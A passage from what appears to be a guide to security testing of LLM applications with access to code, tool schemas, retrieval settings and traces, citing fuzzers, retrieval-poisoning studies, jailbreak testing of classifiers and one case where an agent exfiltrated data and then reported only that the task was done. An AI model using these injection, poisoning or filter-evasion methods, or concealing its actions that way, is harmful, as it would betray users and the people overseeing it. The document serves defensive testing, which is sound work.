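LangChain published a fix 20 days after the report. The official advisory lists 12 vulnerable routes, so Cyata warns against relying on a quick review to decide whether an application is exposed. Cyata recommends upgrading and checking which version is installed in production. A tester needs a list of installed packages as well as the client's code, because the code may specify only a range of acceptable versions.

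### Using the code to choose tests

After finding a suspicious route in the code, the reviewer still has to find a request that makes the model follow it. AgentFuzz, the tool in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, automates this search by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for faults. It first finds the sinks in an agent's code and the functions that lead to them. A language model then uses the names of those functions to write an ordinary-looking request that should make the agent use the relevant tool. AgentFuzz runs the request, measures how close the program came to the sink and revises the request, changing the task if the agent chose the wrong tool or the data if the code rejected a value.

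Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 widely used open-source agents, allowing five minutes for each of 828 calls to sensitive functions. It found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 agents. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable, and they report that 23 received entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. On the same agents, LLMSmith, which mainly relies on reading code, found 10 of the vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms.

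The researchers also replaced the requests derived from function names with standard attack inputs. AgentFuzz then found 19 of 35 known vulnerabilities instead of 34. This measures the value of one use of the code, not the difference between white-box and black-box testing, because AgentFuzz still used feedback from the code to revise its inputs. (A later section covers direct comparisons of testing with and without source code.)

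The list of 35 consists almost entirely of AgentFuzz's own findings, so it gives little indication of what the tool missed. The researchers' review of 83 randomly chosen calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged is better evidence. They found that users could not control the input to 78 of them and that strict checks protected another four. The last was a real vulnerability in the coding agent Devika. AgentFuzz looked for flaws that a single request could trigger, but Devika stored text from one request and passed it to the sensitive function only during a second. If the same rate held for the other unflagged calls, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities, but one case is a weak basis for an estimate.

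*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for vulnerabilities that span several tools. An agent might download a file with one tool, save it with a second and run it with a third, and each step could look reasonable on its own. ChainFuzzer reads the tools' code and works backwards from each sink through the tools that could supply its input, including those that pass data through files, databases or caches. In 20 open-source agents with 998 tools, it confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 required more than one tool. It altered its test inputs to get past the model's refusals, which raised the share that triggered a flaw from 18% to 89%. The total is therefore a count of weaknesses in the tools and doesn't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

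AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer both read source code, so a tester who wants to use them this way needs white-box access to it. Fuzzing research calls them "greybox" fuzzers, but that term refers to their use of feedback from the running program, not to the access a tester needs.

Other systems, such as TaintP2X, analyse code without running the application. TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities, compared with 17 for LLMSmith and seven for AgentFuzz. AgentFuzz scored low mostly because it could not analyse some of the software, such as frameworks it did not support. In a larger set of 4,772 repositories, TaintP2X reported 101 suspicious routes in 75 projects. He et al. sent 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven. Some of the others may be real flaws, but TaintP2X also raised false alarms, including cases where a run-time check blocked the route.

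Automated tracing is quick enough for an ordinary engagement. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) reports analysing 67 agent repositories, with more than 37,000 source files, in 51 minutes. The tester mainly spends time judging which of the resulting routes an attacker could use.

### What the code cannot settle

Whether an attacker can use a route depends partly on the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a deliberately vulnerable concert-ticket assistant, and ran it with seven models in April 2026. The assistant had a tool that could fetch any web address, including those of an administrative service that outsiders could not reach directly. The researchers tried each attack ten times. In the first three attacks below, the attacker used the chat window. In the last, the attacker planted instructions in a customer review, and the system prompt told the model to refuse addresses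 that were not on an approved list.

| Model | Read private records | Change data | Change data, with no visible result | Planted review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

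A reviewer reading TicketOracle's code would find the same flaw whichever model it used, but could not predict these numbers. A black-box tester might find nothing with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 and conclude that the application was sound, but the flaw would still be there if the client later switched to a cheaper model. The zeros are also limited evidence of resistance, because the researchers did not refine their attacks against resistant models and made all ten attempts in one conversation, where earlier refusals may have made later ones more likely.

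The restrictions in the system prompt had equally unpredictable effects. They stopped every attack through the chat window. Against the planted review, they reduced GPT-oss's failures from five in ten to none, but Llama's rose from six to all ten. Of the 34 vulnerabilities AgentFuzz found, 14 could be exploited only after the researchers got past the model's instructions or its own refusals. The code in those cases had no adequate check, so the developers were in effect relying on the model to provide one.

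Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had to read a server log to learn whether the attack with no visible result had worked. Someone who could see only the chat window could have recorded a successful deletion as a failed attempt.

The repository may also differ from the product that customers use. A setting could disable the advisory firm's formula branch, or the firm could run formulas in an isolated environment where malicious code can do little damage. Production could also be less safe than the repository suggests if it uses an older library or an account with excessive permissions. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that checks code and deployment settings for unsafe data flows, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. The scanner found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities in a set of 22 samples, with six false alarms. With so few samples, the result is more a test of the scanner than an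 estimate of how common such faults are.

OWASP advises testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. For a code review, the client should identify the exact code version running in production and supply its settings, with secrets removed. The tester can then check whether the formula branch is enabled, which account runs it and what that account can reach.

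## Tool definitions and retrieval settings: what the model can reach

The advisory firm's assistant can move money only through a tool and quote a brochure only through retrieval. The tool schemas and retrieval settings therefore describe most of what an attacker could do or read by controlling the model. They are much shorter than the source code, and a client that withholds its code can still share them.

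### A small tool schema

The firm's transaction tool might have the following schema, in the format that Anthropic's *define tools* documentation specifies for its Claude models.

```
{
  "name": "execute_transaction",
  "description": "Buys or sells fund units. Use only after
                  the customer has confirmed the order.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account_id": {"type": "string",
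                     "description": "Customer's account number"},
      "fund":       {"type": "string"},
      "action":     {"type": "string", "enum": ["buy", "sell"]},
      "amount":     {"type": "number", "maximum": 5000}
    },
    "required": ["account_id", "fund", "action", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The model writes the tool's `name` to request it, and the orchestration code uses that name to find the right function. The `description` explains in plain text what the tool does, when to use it and how it behaves. The `input_schema` defines the parameters. Under `properties`, each parameter has a type and, optionally, an explanation or a limit, such as `enum`, which lists the only acceptable values, or `maximum`, which sets a ceiling. The `required` list names the parameters that every request must include.

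These lines give a tester several things to check. The confirmation rule is in the description, so it is only an instruction to the model, like a rule in the system prompt. The £5,000 maximum applies to each request, so it would not by itself stop a customer from making five £5,000 purchases in a day. It also has no effect unless the orchestration code or the transaction service checks requests against the schema. The model fills in the account number, so it might fill in someone else's. Marking a parameter as `required` does not guarantee that the customer supplied the value, since Anthropic warns that its smaller Haiku models may infer missing parameters.

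Without the schemas, a tester has to ask the model about its tools or work them out from its behaviour. Asking often gets an answer. When Wu and colleagues asked customised versions of ChatGPT about their tools and knowledge files, they got some details every time, but they did not check that the answers were complete. A tool will go untested if the model does not mention it and no test request triggers it. For example, the firm's assistant might have a tool for closing a customer's account that it uses only after a death. A tester with the schemas can list every tool and record which ones the tests have exercised.

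The client's own list of tools may be out of date if other companies supply some of them. Many companies do this through the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to outside services through servers that supply the tool descriptions. Under the standard, developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A tester should therefore ask for the schemas that the running application loads and the name of each server's operator.

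### What a schema does not show

The most important thing missing from a schema is whether the service behind the tool checks the user's rights. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether they may do what they ask. The firm's transaction service might correctly identify the assistant as the sender of a request without knowing which customer is in the chat. Another customer's account number fits the schema as well as the user's own, because both are strings.

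A program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it is known as a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem with a set R of permitted pairs, each made up of a party and a resource that it may access. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, because it needs the database for administrative work. If the agent runs the query with its own access rights, the employee gets the salaries.

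Agents often run tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) lists this among the main security problems of systems that serve several organisations or departments.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of three popular frameworks: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers limit which tools the model can call, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised before running it. In a demonstration with LangChain and a simulated merchant, a request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account went through because it had the right form.

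The frameworks leave this check to the application's developers, who can add it in the orchestration code or in the service. The Model Context Protocol requires the server to validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls. A tester who knows that an application uses LangChain or this protocol therefore knows which check to look for, but not whether anyone has implemented it.

### The token-reset chatbot

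Include Security's scoping guide gives an invented example of a customer-support chatbot that can reset a user's token. A token is a secret value, such as an access key, that lets its holder use another service. The chatbot resets tokens by calling an account management service that has no other function. The rule that users may reset only their own token is in the system prompt, and the service does not enforce it.

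A user called Eve asks the chatbot to reset Bob's token, and the model refuses. Eve rewords the request, the model wrongly treats it as coming from Bob, and the chatbot resets the token and shows Eve the new one. Eve can now use the new token to access the other service as Bob.

A black-box tester who tried only the first request would report that the chatbot refuses to reset other people's tokens. A more persistent tester might find a wording that works, but would need a test account for Bob to confirm it, because the model's reply can describe a reset that never happened and include a made-up token. Even a confirmed reset would not show why the service accepted the request. After 50 refusals, the tester still would not know whether the service would stop a request that got past the model.

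A grey-box tester with the system prompt can see the ownership rule. If the tester also has the schema and it includes a username field, they can infer that the model chooses whose token to reset. The flaw is still only a suspicion, because the service could compare that username with the logged-in user. With test credentials for the service, the tester can find out whether it does by bypassing the model and requesting a reset of Bob's token on Eve's behalf.

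The tester should call the service with the same credentials as the orchestration code, in a test copy of the application. If the chatbot calls the service under its own account, the service receives only the chatbot's identity, not Eve's. A tester who used Eve's personal credentials might get a correct refusal and wrongly conclude that the service was safe.

A white-box tester can read the service's code and see that nothing compares the user with the token's owner. The tester can also find out which other programs call the service and might break if a check were added. The direct request is still worth sending, because a gateway in front of the service may apply its own check.

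Include Security would prefer to remove the model's access to the function and have the chatbot tell users how to reset the token themselves. If the chatbot has to perform the reset, the model should write only the body of the request, such as the name of the action. The application then adds the user's own credentials in a header that the model cannot read or change. The service uses the header to determine whose token to reset, so the schema no longer needs a username field, and Eve can reset only her own token however she words the request.

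A smaller remaining risk is that prompt injection could make the chatbot reset Eve's token without her asking, which would cut off any program that relies on the old one. Include Security also recommends a confirmation step outside the model, so that Eve can refuse the reset.

### Testing the service without the model

OWASP's testing guidance recommends the same kind of direct test for tools in general, with testers sending their own tool requests to the access-control layer or the gateway, independently of the model.

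As with the TicketOracle attacks, the results of tests run through the model depend heavily on which model the client uses. Mellafe Zuvic reports a comparison of 27 models in which injected text presented an unauthorised action as necessary for the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. Testing the service with a direct request removes this variation, so the result still holds if the client later changes models.

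Direct requests can also include values that a model would rarely produce. Mellafe Zuvic built a program called ScopeGate that sits between the model and its tools and checks every call against a policy the model cannot change. The policy lists the permitted tools and values, such as approved accounts, and sets a ceiling on payments. Tests showed that an early version allowed payments whose amount was "not a number", a special value computers use for undefined results. The program blocked a payment only if its amount was above the ceiling, and any comparison with this value comes out false. A tester limited to a chat window would probably not have found this error. The corrected version blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised requests from a model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. Both were the developer's own tests, and neither rules out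 other ways around the program.

For the advisory firm's transaction tool, a tester could send another customer's account number, a negative amount, the same order twice, and several orders that together exceed the daily limit. The last test is especially important because Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted calls as one of the main gaps in current systems.

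OWASP advises testers to first confirm that each control works under normal conditions. Otherwise, a service that refuses every request because the test credentials have expired would look secure. A direct test can't show whether an attacker could make the model send the harmful request, so the tester still has to try the attack through the application.

### How retrieval settings work

Retrieval settings determine which text can enter the model's input. The firm's settings might look like this.

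```
sources:           fund_brochures, suitability_rules,
                   customer_letters
passage_length:    128 tokens
embedding_model:   (name and version)
passages_returned: 3
filter:            status = "current"
```

The first line lists the document sources. If staff approve every brochure, only an insider or someone who breaks in can plant a false one. If the application collects brochures from fund companies' websites every night, anyone who can edit one of those sites can supply text to the model. A tester who has only the chat window may not be able to tell which arrangement is in use.

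Software splits each document into passages, here of up to 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model receives only passages, not whole documents, so a split can separate a claim from the warning that qualifies it. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks a question, the application converts it in the same way, ranks the passages by their similarity to it and returns the top three. Some systems also match keywords, and some add a reranker, a second model that reads the question alongside each leading candidate and reorders the candidates.

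The filter is a condition that a passage has to meet before the application may use it. Arceo and Narsing point out that ranking and permission are unrelated, because a passage can be highly relevant to a question and still belong to someone else. For a question q from user u, they say secure retrieval should return only the documents d in the collection D that meet two conditions:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

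Here θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. The firm's filter excludes superseded documents but has no condition about the user.

### Two customers and a missing condition

Suppose the firm keeps its letters to two customers, Asha and Ben, in the same store. Asha has three letters about her pension and none about inheritance tax. A tester uses Asha's account to ask about each subject, and the passages get these similarity scores.

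| Passage | Question about pensions | Question about inheritance tax |
|---|---|---|
| Asha's first pension letter | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Asha's second pension letter | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Asha's third pension letter | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Ben's pension letter | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Ben's inheritance letter | 0.35 | 0.83 |

For the pension question, Asha's letters take all three places and Ben's narrowly misses out. If the tester asks only about matters that Asha's letters cover, this may happen every time, and the test will appear to show no problem. The question about inheritance tax retrieves both of Ben's letters, but the tester might still not notice. The model could give a general answer, or mention a £40,000 gift that a tester who knows nothing about Ben's affairs would assume it had made up.

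A tester who can read the settings can see that the filter has no condition on the customer. To confirm the leak, the tester can set up a second test account, put a harmless but distinctive phrase in one of its letters, and search for it from the first account. OWASP recommends querying the retriever directly with different users' credentials, and treats any unauthorised passage it returns as a failure, even if the model does not use it. Traces that show the retrieved passages would also expose the leak, but only for questions that someone had already asked.

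Arceo and Narsing tested how access filters affect retrieval. They created 100 documents for each of three invented departments, with some overlap in subject, and had users ask for material belonging to other departments. Without filters, 98% to 100% of these questions retrieved at least one passage the user had no right to see, compared with none when filters were applied.

The researchers wrote these questions to reach other departments' documents, so the figures do not estimate how often ordinary questions cause leaks. They count what the retriever returned, not what the model disclosed. The researchers also tried 90 prompt injections. Without filters, 62% to 80% of them retrieved another department's data, but they did so through the normal ranking of passages, so an application with no access filter can leak data without any attack.

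A correct filter can still fail if the information it relies on is wrong. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, warns that employees may accidentally change a document's tags and that weak database permissions can expose stored passages directly. If someone marks Ben's letter as available to all customers, even a correct filter will let it through. OWASP also advises checking that when staff delete or restrict a document, the change reaches the search index and any cached results. The settings show only the intended rule, so the tester also has to check the stored data.

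Where the application applies the filter also matters. Arceo and Narsing found that filters worked equally well on the client and on the server, but a user who controls the client can skip a filter that runs on it. Some databases filter passages only after ranking them, which keeps other people's passages out but can also discard most of the search results. In one test, the share of relevant passages among the top five fell from 100% with 100 stored passages to 0.2% with 50,000. A tester might therefore see no leak in such a system only because it retrieved almost nothing.

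Another option is to give each customer a separate index. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of Model Context Protocol security, cites Amazon's advice to use either separate indexes or filters on a shared one. With separate indexes, the tester checks how the application chooses the index for each user.

### Knowledge of the retriever and poisoned documents

Access filters do not protect against a harmful document that the user is allowed to read. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants text in a source so that the application retrieves it and gives a wrong answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early and influential study, tested whether attackers do better when they know the retriever.

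Neither kind of attacker in the study could read the document store or use the application's language model. For each of 100 target questions, the attacker planted five texts in a store of millions. One kind of attacker knew nothing about the retriever, while the other had its full parameters and could use them to adjust the planted texts. The table shows how often the application gave the attacker's chosen answer when it used PaLM 2, then Google's language model.

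| Question set | Retriever unknown | Retriever known |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 90% |

Knowledge of the retriever changed the attack's success rate by less than three points on each question set, averaged over the study's eight language models. The uninformed attacker's texts already reached the model almost every time, which left little room for improvement. The application also retrieved five passages per question, as many as the attacker had planted, so the false texts could fill every place. The attack succeeded less often when the application retrieved more passages. Adjusting a text to suit the retriever may also have made it slightly less effective at misleading the language model.

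Later work reduced the number of planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one for each question.

But two studies from 2026 found that the early attacks worked much less well in realistic systems. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the drop to document splitting. Earlier experiments often used very short documents that the software left whole. When the software splits a longer document, it can cut the planted text in two, and neither half may be similar enough to the question for the application to retrieve it. The earlier attacks also lost 40% to 50% of their effectiveness when users phrased the question differently. Hu and colleagues warn that people who test their own systems with these attacks may get a false sense of security.

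They then trained a language model to write texts that still work after such a split and when the question is reworded. The attacker knew nothing about the target's passage length, retriever or number of passages, and planted one text for each question. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 8B as the application's model, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the best earlier method. An attacker can therefore compensate for not knowing the settings by preparing for many possible ones, while a tester who knows them can test the relevant case directly.

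*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a reranker trained on ordinary documents from the same field. On Natural Questions, again with Llama 3 8B, adding the reranker cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. The researchers then designed a stronger attack, which reached 63.0% with no knowledge of the reranker and 72.2% when they used the reranker's parameters to alter about 1% of the characters in the planted texts.

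In Yang and colleagues' tests, which covered three question sets, two rerankers and three language models, the benefit of knowing the reranker ranged from nothing to about 19 points. It was smallest on HotpotQA, where the uninformed attack already did well. Hu and colleagues found that a reranker had only a limited effect on their attack, which still succeeded 78% of the time. They used a ready-made reranker, whereas Yang and colleagues trained theirs for the task and added a step that removed the advantage that planted texts gain by repeating the question. A tester who knows only that an application uses a reranker therefore can't tell how much protection it provides.

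Knowing a similar reranker was much less useful than knowing the right one. Yang and colleagues also adjusted planted texts for one reranker and tested them on the other. On MS-MARCO and HotpotQA, these texts did about as well as those written with no knowledge of any reranker, or slightly worse. But in the coding-agent experiments, related system prompts helped as much as exact ones. A related prompt probably contains many of the same rules, whereas these small changes to characters exploit the quirks of one model. To reproduce the strongest attack, a tester therefore needs the exact reranker, including any extra training the client has given it.

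The poisoning experiments used factual questions with short answers, and the two 2026 studies mostly used small language models, so their percentages may not apply to an assistant that gives financial advice. The experiments are more useful for understanding why a test might fail. If a tester plants a false brochure and the assistant's advice does not change, the software may have split the text badly, the reranker may have ranked it too low, or the model may have received it but not used it. OWASP recommends loading the test document through the application's real ingestion process and confirming that retrieval returns it before testing how the model responds. A tester with only the chat window usually cannot separate these steps, and may conclude that the model resisted a document it never received.

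## Logs, traces and safeguards that can be switched off

When a planted document has no effect on an application, a trace can usually show which step stopped it. Suppose a tester puts a false claim about a fund in one of the advisory firm's brochures, then asks the assistant about that fund. The trace might look like this.

```
run 0417       test copy, code version 8.2, test customer 3
message        asks how the Alder bond fund compares with cash
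retrieval      returned passages 118, 204 and 377
input filter   removed passage 204 (score 0.91, limit 0.80)
model call     1,840 tokens in, 212 tokens out
tool calls     none
display        answer of 140 words
```

The false claim is in passage 204. Retrieval found the passage, but the input filter, which screens text before it reaches the model, scored it 0.91 for resemblance to an attack and removed it. The model never received the claim, so the run doesn't show how the model would have treated it. The tester can also use the score to see how far the wording was from getting through. The customer's screen shows only an ordinary answer about a bond fund.

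### What applications record

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, lists the fields that a tracing tool can save for each call to a model. These include the model requested, the model that replied, settings such as the output limit, the number of input and output tokens, and any error. The tracing tool can also save the text of the messages, the system instructions and the tool schemas, but only if the developers opt in. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool schemas can be large.

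A client that turned on tracing with the default settings may have a record that 1,840 tokens entered the model but no record of the text itself, so a tester could not tell whether it included the planted claim. Because the assembled text usually disappears when the request ends, the client has to switch on content recording before testing starts. If the tests run in a copy of the application with invented customers, the traces contain no real person's data, which removes the most common reason for refusing to share them.

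For older events, the tester depends on the records the client kept. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that the main constraint is often whether logs exist. They expect the European Union's AI Act to raise the minimum level of logging, since it requires high-risk systems to support automatic recording of events.

### The client's own evaluation records

Many clients also have results from tests their developers ran before a release. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a benchmark test as having a dataset of prompts (often with reference answers), a metric and an evaluator. The evaluator may be a simple program, another language model, or a mix of software and human review. A tester who has all three parts can see what the developers tested and what they left out. The advisory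 firm might have 200 tests for unsuitable advice and none that involve the transaction tool.

A summary percentage is much less useful, because it may be wrong in a way that is visible only in the individual runs. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited an existing benchmark for indirect prompt injection and the software that ran it. The software placed the attacker's text in the test environment only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases, and it gave no warning when none matched. As a result, 39 of the 43 attack texts never reached the agent, but the software counted all 43 as attacks.

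The scoring was also faulty. It recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task required that tool. Shaw applied this rule to 258 saved attack runs and got a success rate of 21.7%. Checking each call's arguments as well as the tool's name brought the rate for the same runs down to 1.2%.

The audited benchmark had reported a 62.8% success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. With both faults corrected, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 tests and never followed it. Shaw does not conclude that the model is safe, because the attacks were fixed texts that nobody had adapted to it. The old software saved only overall percentages, so readers of its reports could not have found either fault.

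Shaw's replacement software saves a trace of every test, with each tool call, its arguments and result, and each safeguard's decision. It also records the model, code version, installed packages and a digital fingerprint of the test set. A tester can reasonably ask a client for these records. If the client has only the percentages, the tester should treat them as a guide to what the developers thought worth testing.

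### Four reasons an attack can fail

In the run described at the start of this section, a filter removed the planted claim. The customer would have seen much the same answer if retrieval had never found the claim, if the model had read and ignored it, or if the model had acted on it and a later check had blocked the action.

| What happened | What the trace contains | What the tester can conclude |
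|---|---|---|
| Retrieval did not return the planted text | A list of passages without it | Nothing yet about the filter or the model |
| An input filter removed it | The filter's decision on that passage | The filter caught this wording, and the model remains untested |
| The model received it and did not act on it | The text in the model's input, with no related tool call or change in the answer | This model resisted this text in this run |
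| A later check blocked the action | A harmful tool request, followed by a refusal | An attacker can steer the model, and the check is what protected the customer |

The last case deserves the client's closest attention because the model failed and one piece of ordinary software prevented a loss. A black-box tester would record it as a failed attack, like the other three.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded on a set of office tasks, with or without a defence. The traces showed that the planted instructions had not been misplaced, because the agent had opened the calendar entry containing them and then answered only the user's question. The agent could also carry out three of the six actions the attacker wanted when asked directly, so at least some of the attacks were possible. On banking and messaging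 tasks, where the user had asked the agent to take an action, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 19% and 58% of the time, respectively. The office tasks therefore did not test the defence, since the attacks failed even without it.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, used traces to sort the outcomes of many more attacks. They built 90 cases in which an agent does office work, maintains a code repository or settles disputes between buyers and sellers. The planted text tries to corrupt the task in progress, for example by raising a refund, instead of giving the agent a new task. With no defence, attacks succeeded at similar rates against GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 11.1% and 10.2% of the traced runs. But Sonnet openly rejected the planted text in 44.3% of runs and GLM-5 in only 25.1%. In most of GLM-5's other runs, the trace contained no sign that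 the model had engaged with the text at all, so it is unknown why those attacks failed. A language model labelled the traces, and Zhang and colleagues treat the labels as secondary evidence.

The traces also helped to show which safeguards worked. A filter that removes suspicious content before the agent reads it cut the average attack success rate across five models from 17.0% to 6.6%. It completely removed about 80% of the texts that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but only about 30% of those that misstated a fact or misdescribed something the agent had read. A tester who planted only the first, more obvious kind of text would overestimate the filter. Two other defences, which check the agent's tool calls, blocked only 11 of the 173 corrupted calls that agents issued in the traced runs with these defences.

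One of these checkers, Progent, also stopped some attacks by accident. In 13% to 16% of its runs, the planted text never appeared in the trace because Progent had blocked ordinary actions and the agent had departed from its usual steps. A black-box tester could have counted those runs as ones where the agent successfully resisted attacks. Across all five models, agents using Progent completed 74.9% of tasks that contained no attack, compared with 95.3% without a defence.

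An attack can also succeed while appearing to fail. Shaw ran 43 attacks on an undefended agent using GPT-5.6-terra, and one worked. The agent sent the data to the attacker and then told the user only that the requested task was complete. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why a tester should check the tool calls before recording a failure.

### What a trace leaves out

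Reading the trace of a long run by hand is slow. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a program that reconstructs the path of an injection from an agent's logs. On 300 logs from each of two public test sets, the program detected 97% of the injections and correctly identified where 94% of them had entered. Its errors came partly from misreading the agent's written reasoning and partly from agents that had strayed from the user's request without being attacked.

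A trace records the order of events, so the tester still has to infer what caused what. If the assistant recommends a poor fund after reading a false brochure, it might have made the same recommendation without it. To find out, the tester can remove the brochure, ask the question again several times and compare the answers.

Traces record only what someone has already done, so the tester still needs the code to find untried paths around the policy check.

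### Testing inside the pipeline in Singapore

Outside testers do not always get traces. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed LLM applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Every application had to be live or intended for release, and an outside party had to test it. Most tests concerned accuracy and reliability, although some included attacks.

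AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* makes four recommendations, including to "look under the hood". At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised medical reports and recommended how to monitor each patient. Besides comparing the final recommendation with a medical expert's, the testing firm, Softserve, added two tests inside the application. It compared the facts the model had extracted from the reports with the expert's list, and worked out what those facts implied under the official guideline, which is a fixed decision tree. If a recommendation was wrong, the testers could then see whether the model had misread the report or made a mistake later.

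These extra tests could run as ordinary programs, with no language model to judge the answers. They took more work, and the AI Verify Foundation considers them best suited to applications where errors have serious consequences. It considers testing at intermediate points necessary for agents. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, based on their work at BMW and Amazon Web Services. They say that tests from the user's perspective do not help developers find the cause of a fault, and they use traces to test an agent's individual steps.

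IMDA adds that a correct answer can hide a fault. An application might retrieve irrelevant documents and still answer correctly, perhaps because the model had learned the answer in training. A tester who looked only at outputs would pass it, and the fault would appear later, when a user asked something the model could not answer without relevant documents.

The pilot's closest example to a security assessment was a test of CheckMate, a volunteer-run service in which an agent checks suspicious messages that people send through WhatsApp. AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) describes how Advai, a British testing company, sent inputs directly to the application and retrieved a trace of each run. Each test's identifier recorded the kind of input, the objective, the experiment and the repeat, so the testers could match a result to the exact attempt. Advai could refine its attacks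 because it knew how the agent handed work from one step to the next.

Advai recorded 137 hours of work, spending six on connecting to the application and the other 131 on human evaluation and building a partly automated test generator. CheckMate's volunteers also spent considerable time arranging access that would not disrupt the live service. The application resisted many of the attacks. AI Verify Foundation attributes this to the application's design, including separate reviews of inputs and outputs and a restriction to single exchanges.

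Some other testers reported that they could not get detailed traces from inside the application, which limited what they could test and debug. Confidentiality and privacy rules also restricted access to system prompts and test data, and sometimes to the application itself. Practitioners in the pilot judged that inside access helps, but the pilot did not measure how much, because it did not test any application both with and without traces.

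The CheckMate case study also warns that revealing too much about an application's internal design makes it more vulnerable. As with system prompts, this risk is a better reason to keep the details from the public than from testers under contract.

### Switching a safeguard off

A trace shows which safeguard stopped an attack. It cannot show what would have happened without that safeguard, because the run ended there or continued with the harmful text removed. The client can let the tester find out by switching the safeguard off in a test copy. IMDA recommends testing components in general this way, by running the system with and without each one and comparing the results.

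Suppose a tester plants 100 different false claims in the advisory firm's brochures. None affects the advice with every safeguard on, but 40 do with the input filter off. The firm now knows that it relies heavily on that filter to stop these claims, and that a claim worded to get past it would often work. If none of the 100 had worked with the filter off, the model or another safeguard would have been stopping them too, and a gap in the filter would be less of a risk. A tester with only black-box access couldn't distinguish these two cases, because none of the claims would affect the advice in either.

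A client can switch off its own filters and policy checks, but usually not the safeguards that the model's provider runs. The most detailed public accounts of testing with safeguards switched off therefore come from the providers. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described work with two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of this work concerned jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce material its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works for many different requests.

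Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks (*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). It also gave them details of the safeguards' design, known vulnerabilities and the rules on prohibited content. It supplied the models in several configurations, from no protection to full protection, so the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences one at a time.

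They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked. An attacker normally learns only that a request was blocked. A score that falls from 0.95 to 0.82 shows that a change in wording helped, even though the filter blocked both versions.

The testers found several kinds of weakness, including ways to hide harmful content from the classifiers. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that case. The company concluded that deeper access enables "more sophisticated vulnerability discovery", and that documentation let the testers focus on valuable areas instead of searching blindly.

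OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for UK AISI, which began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with some protections removed, and its internal policy guidance. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, to learn why a monitor had allowed or flagged something. OpenAI disabled some safeguards at the testers' request so that they could examine others separately, and turned off the system that bans accounts for suspicious use.

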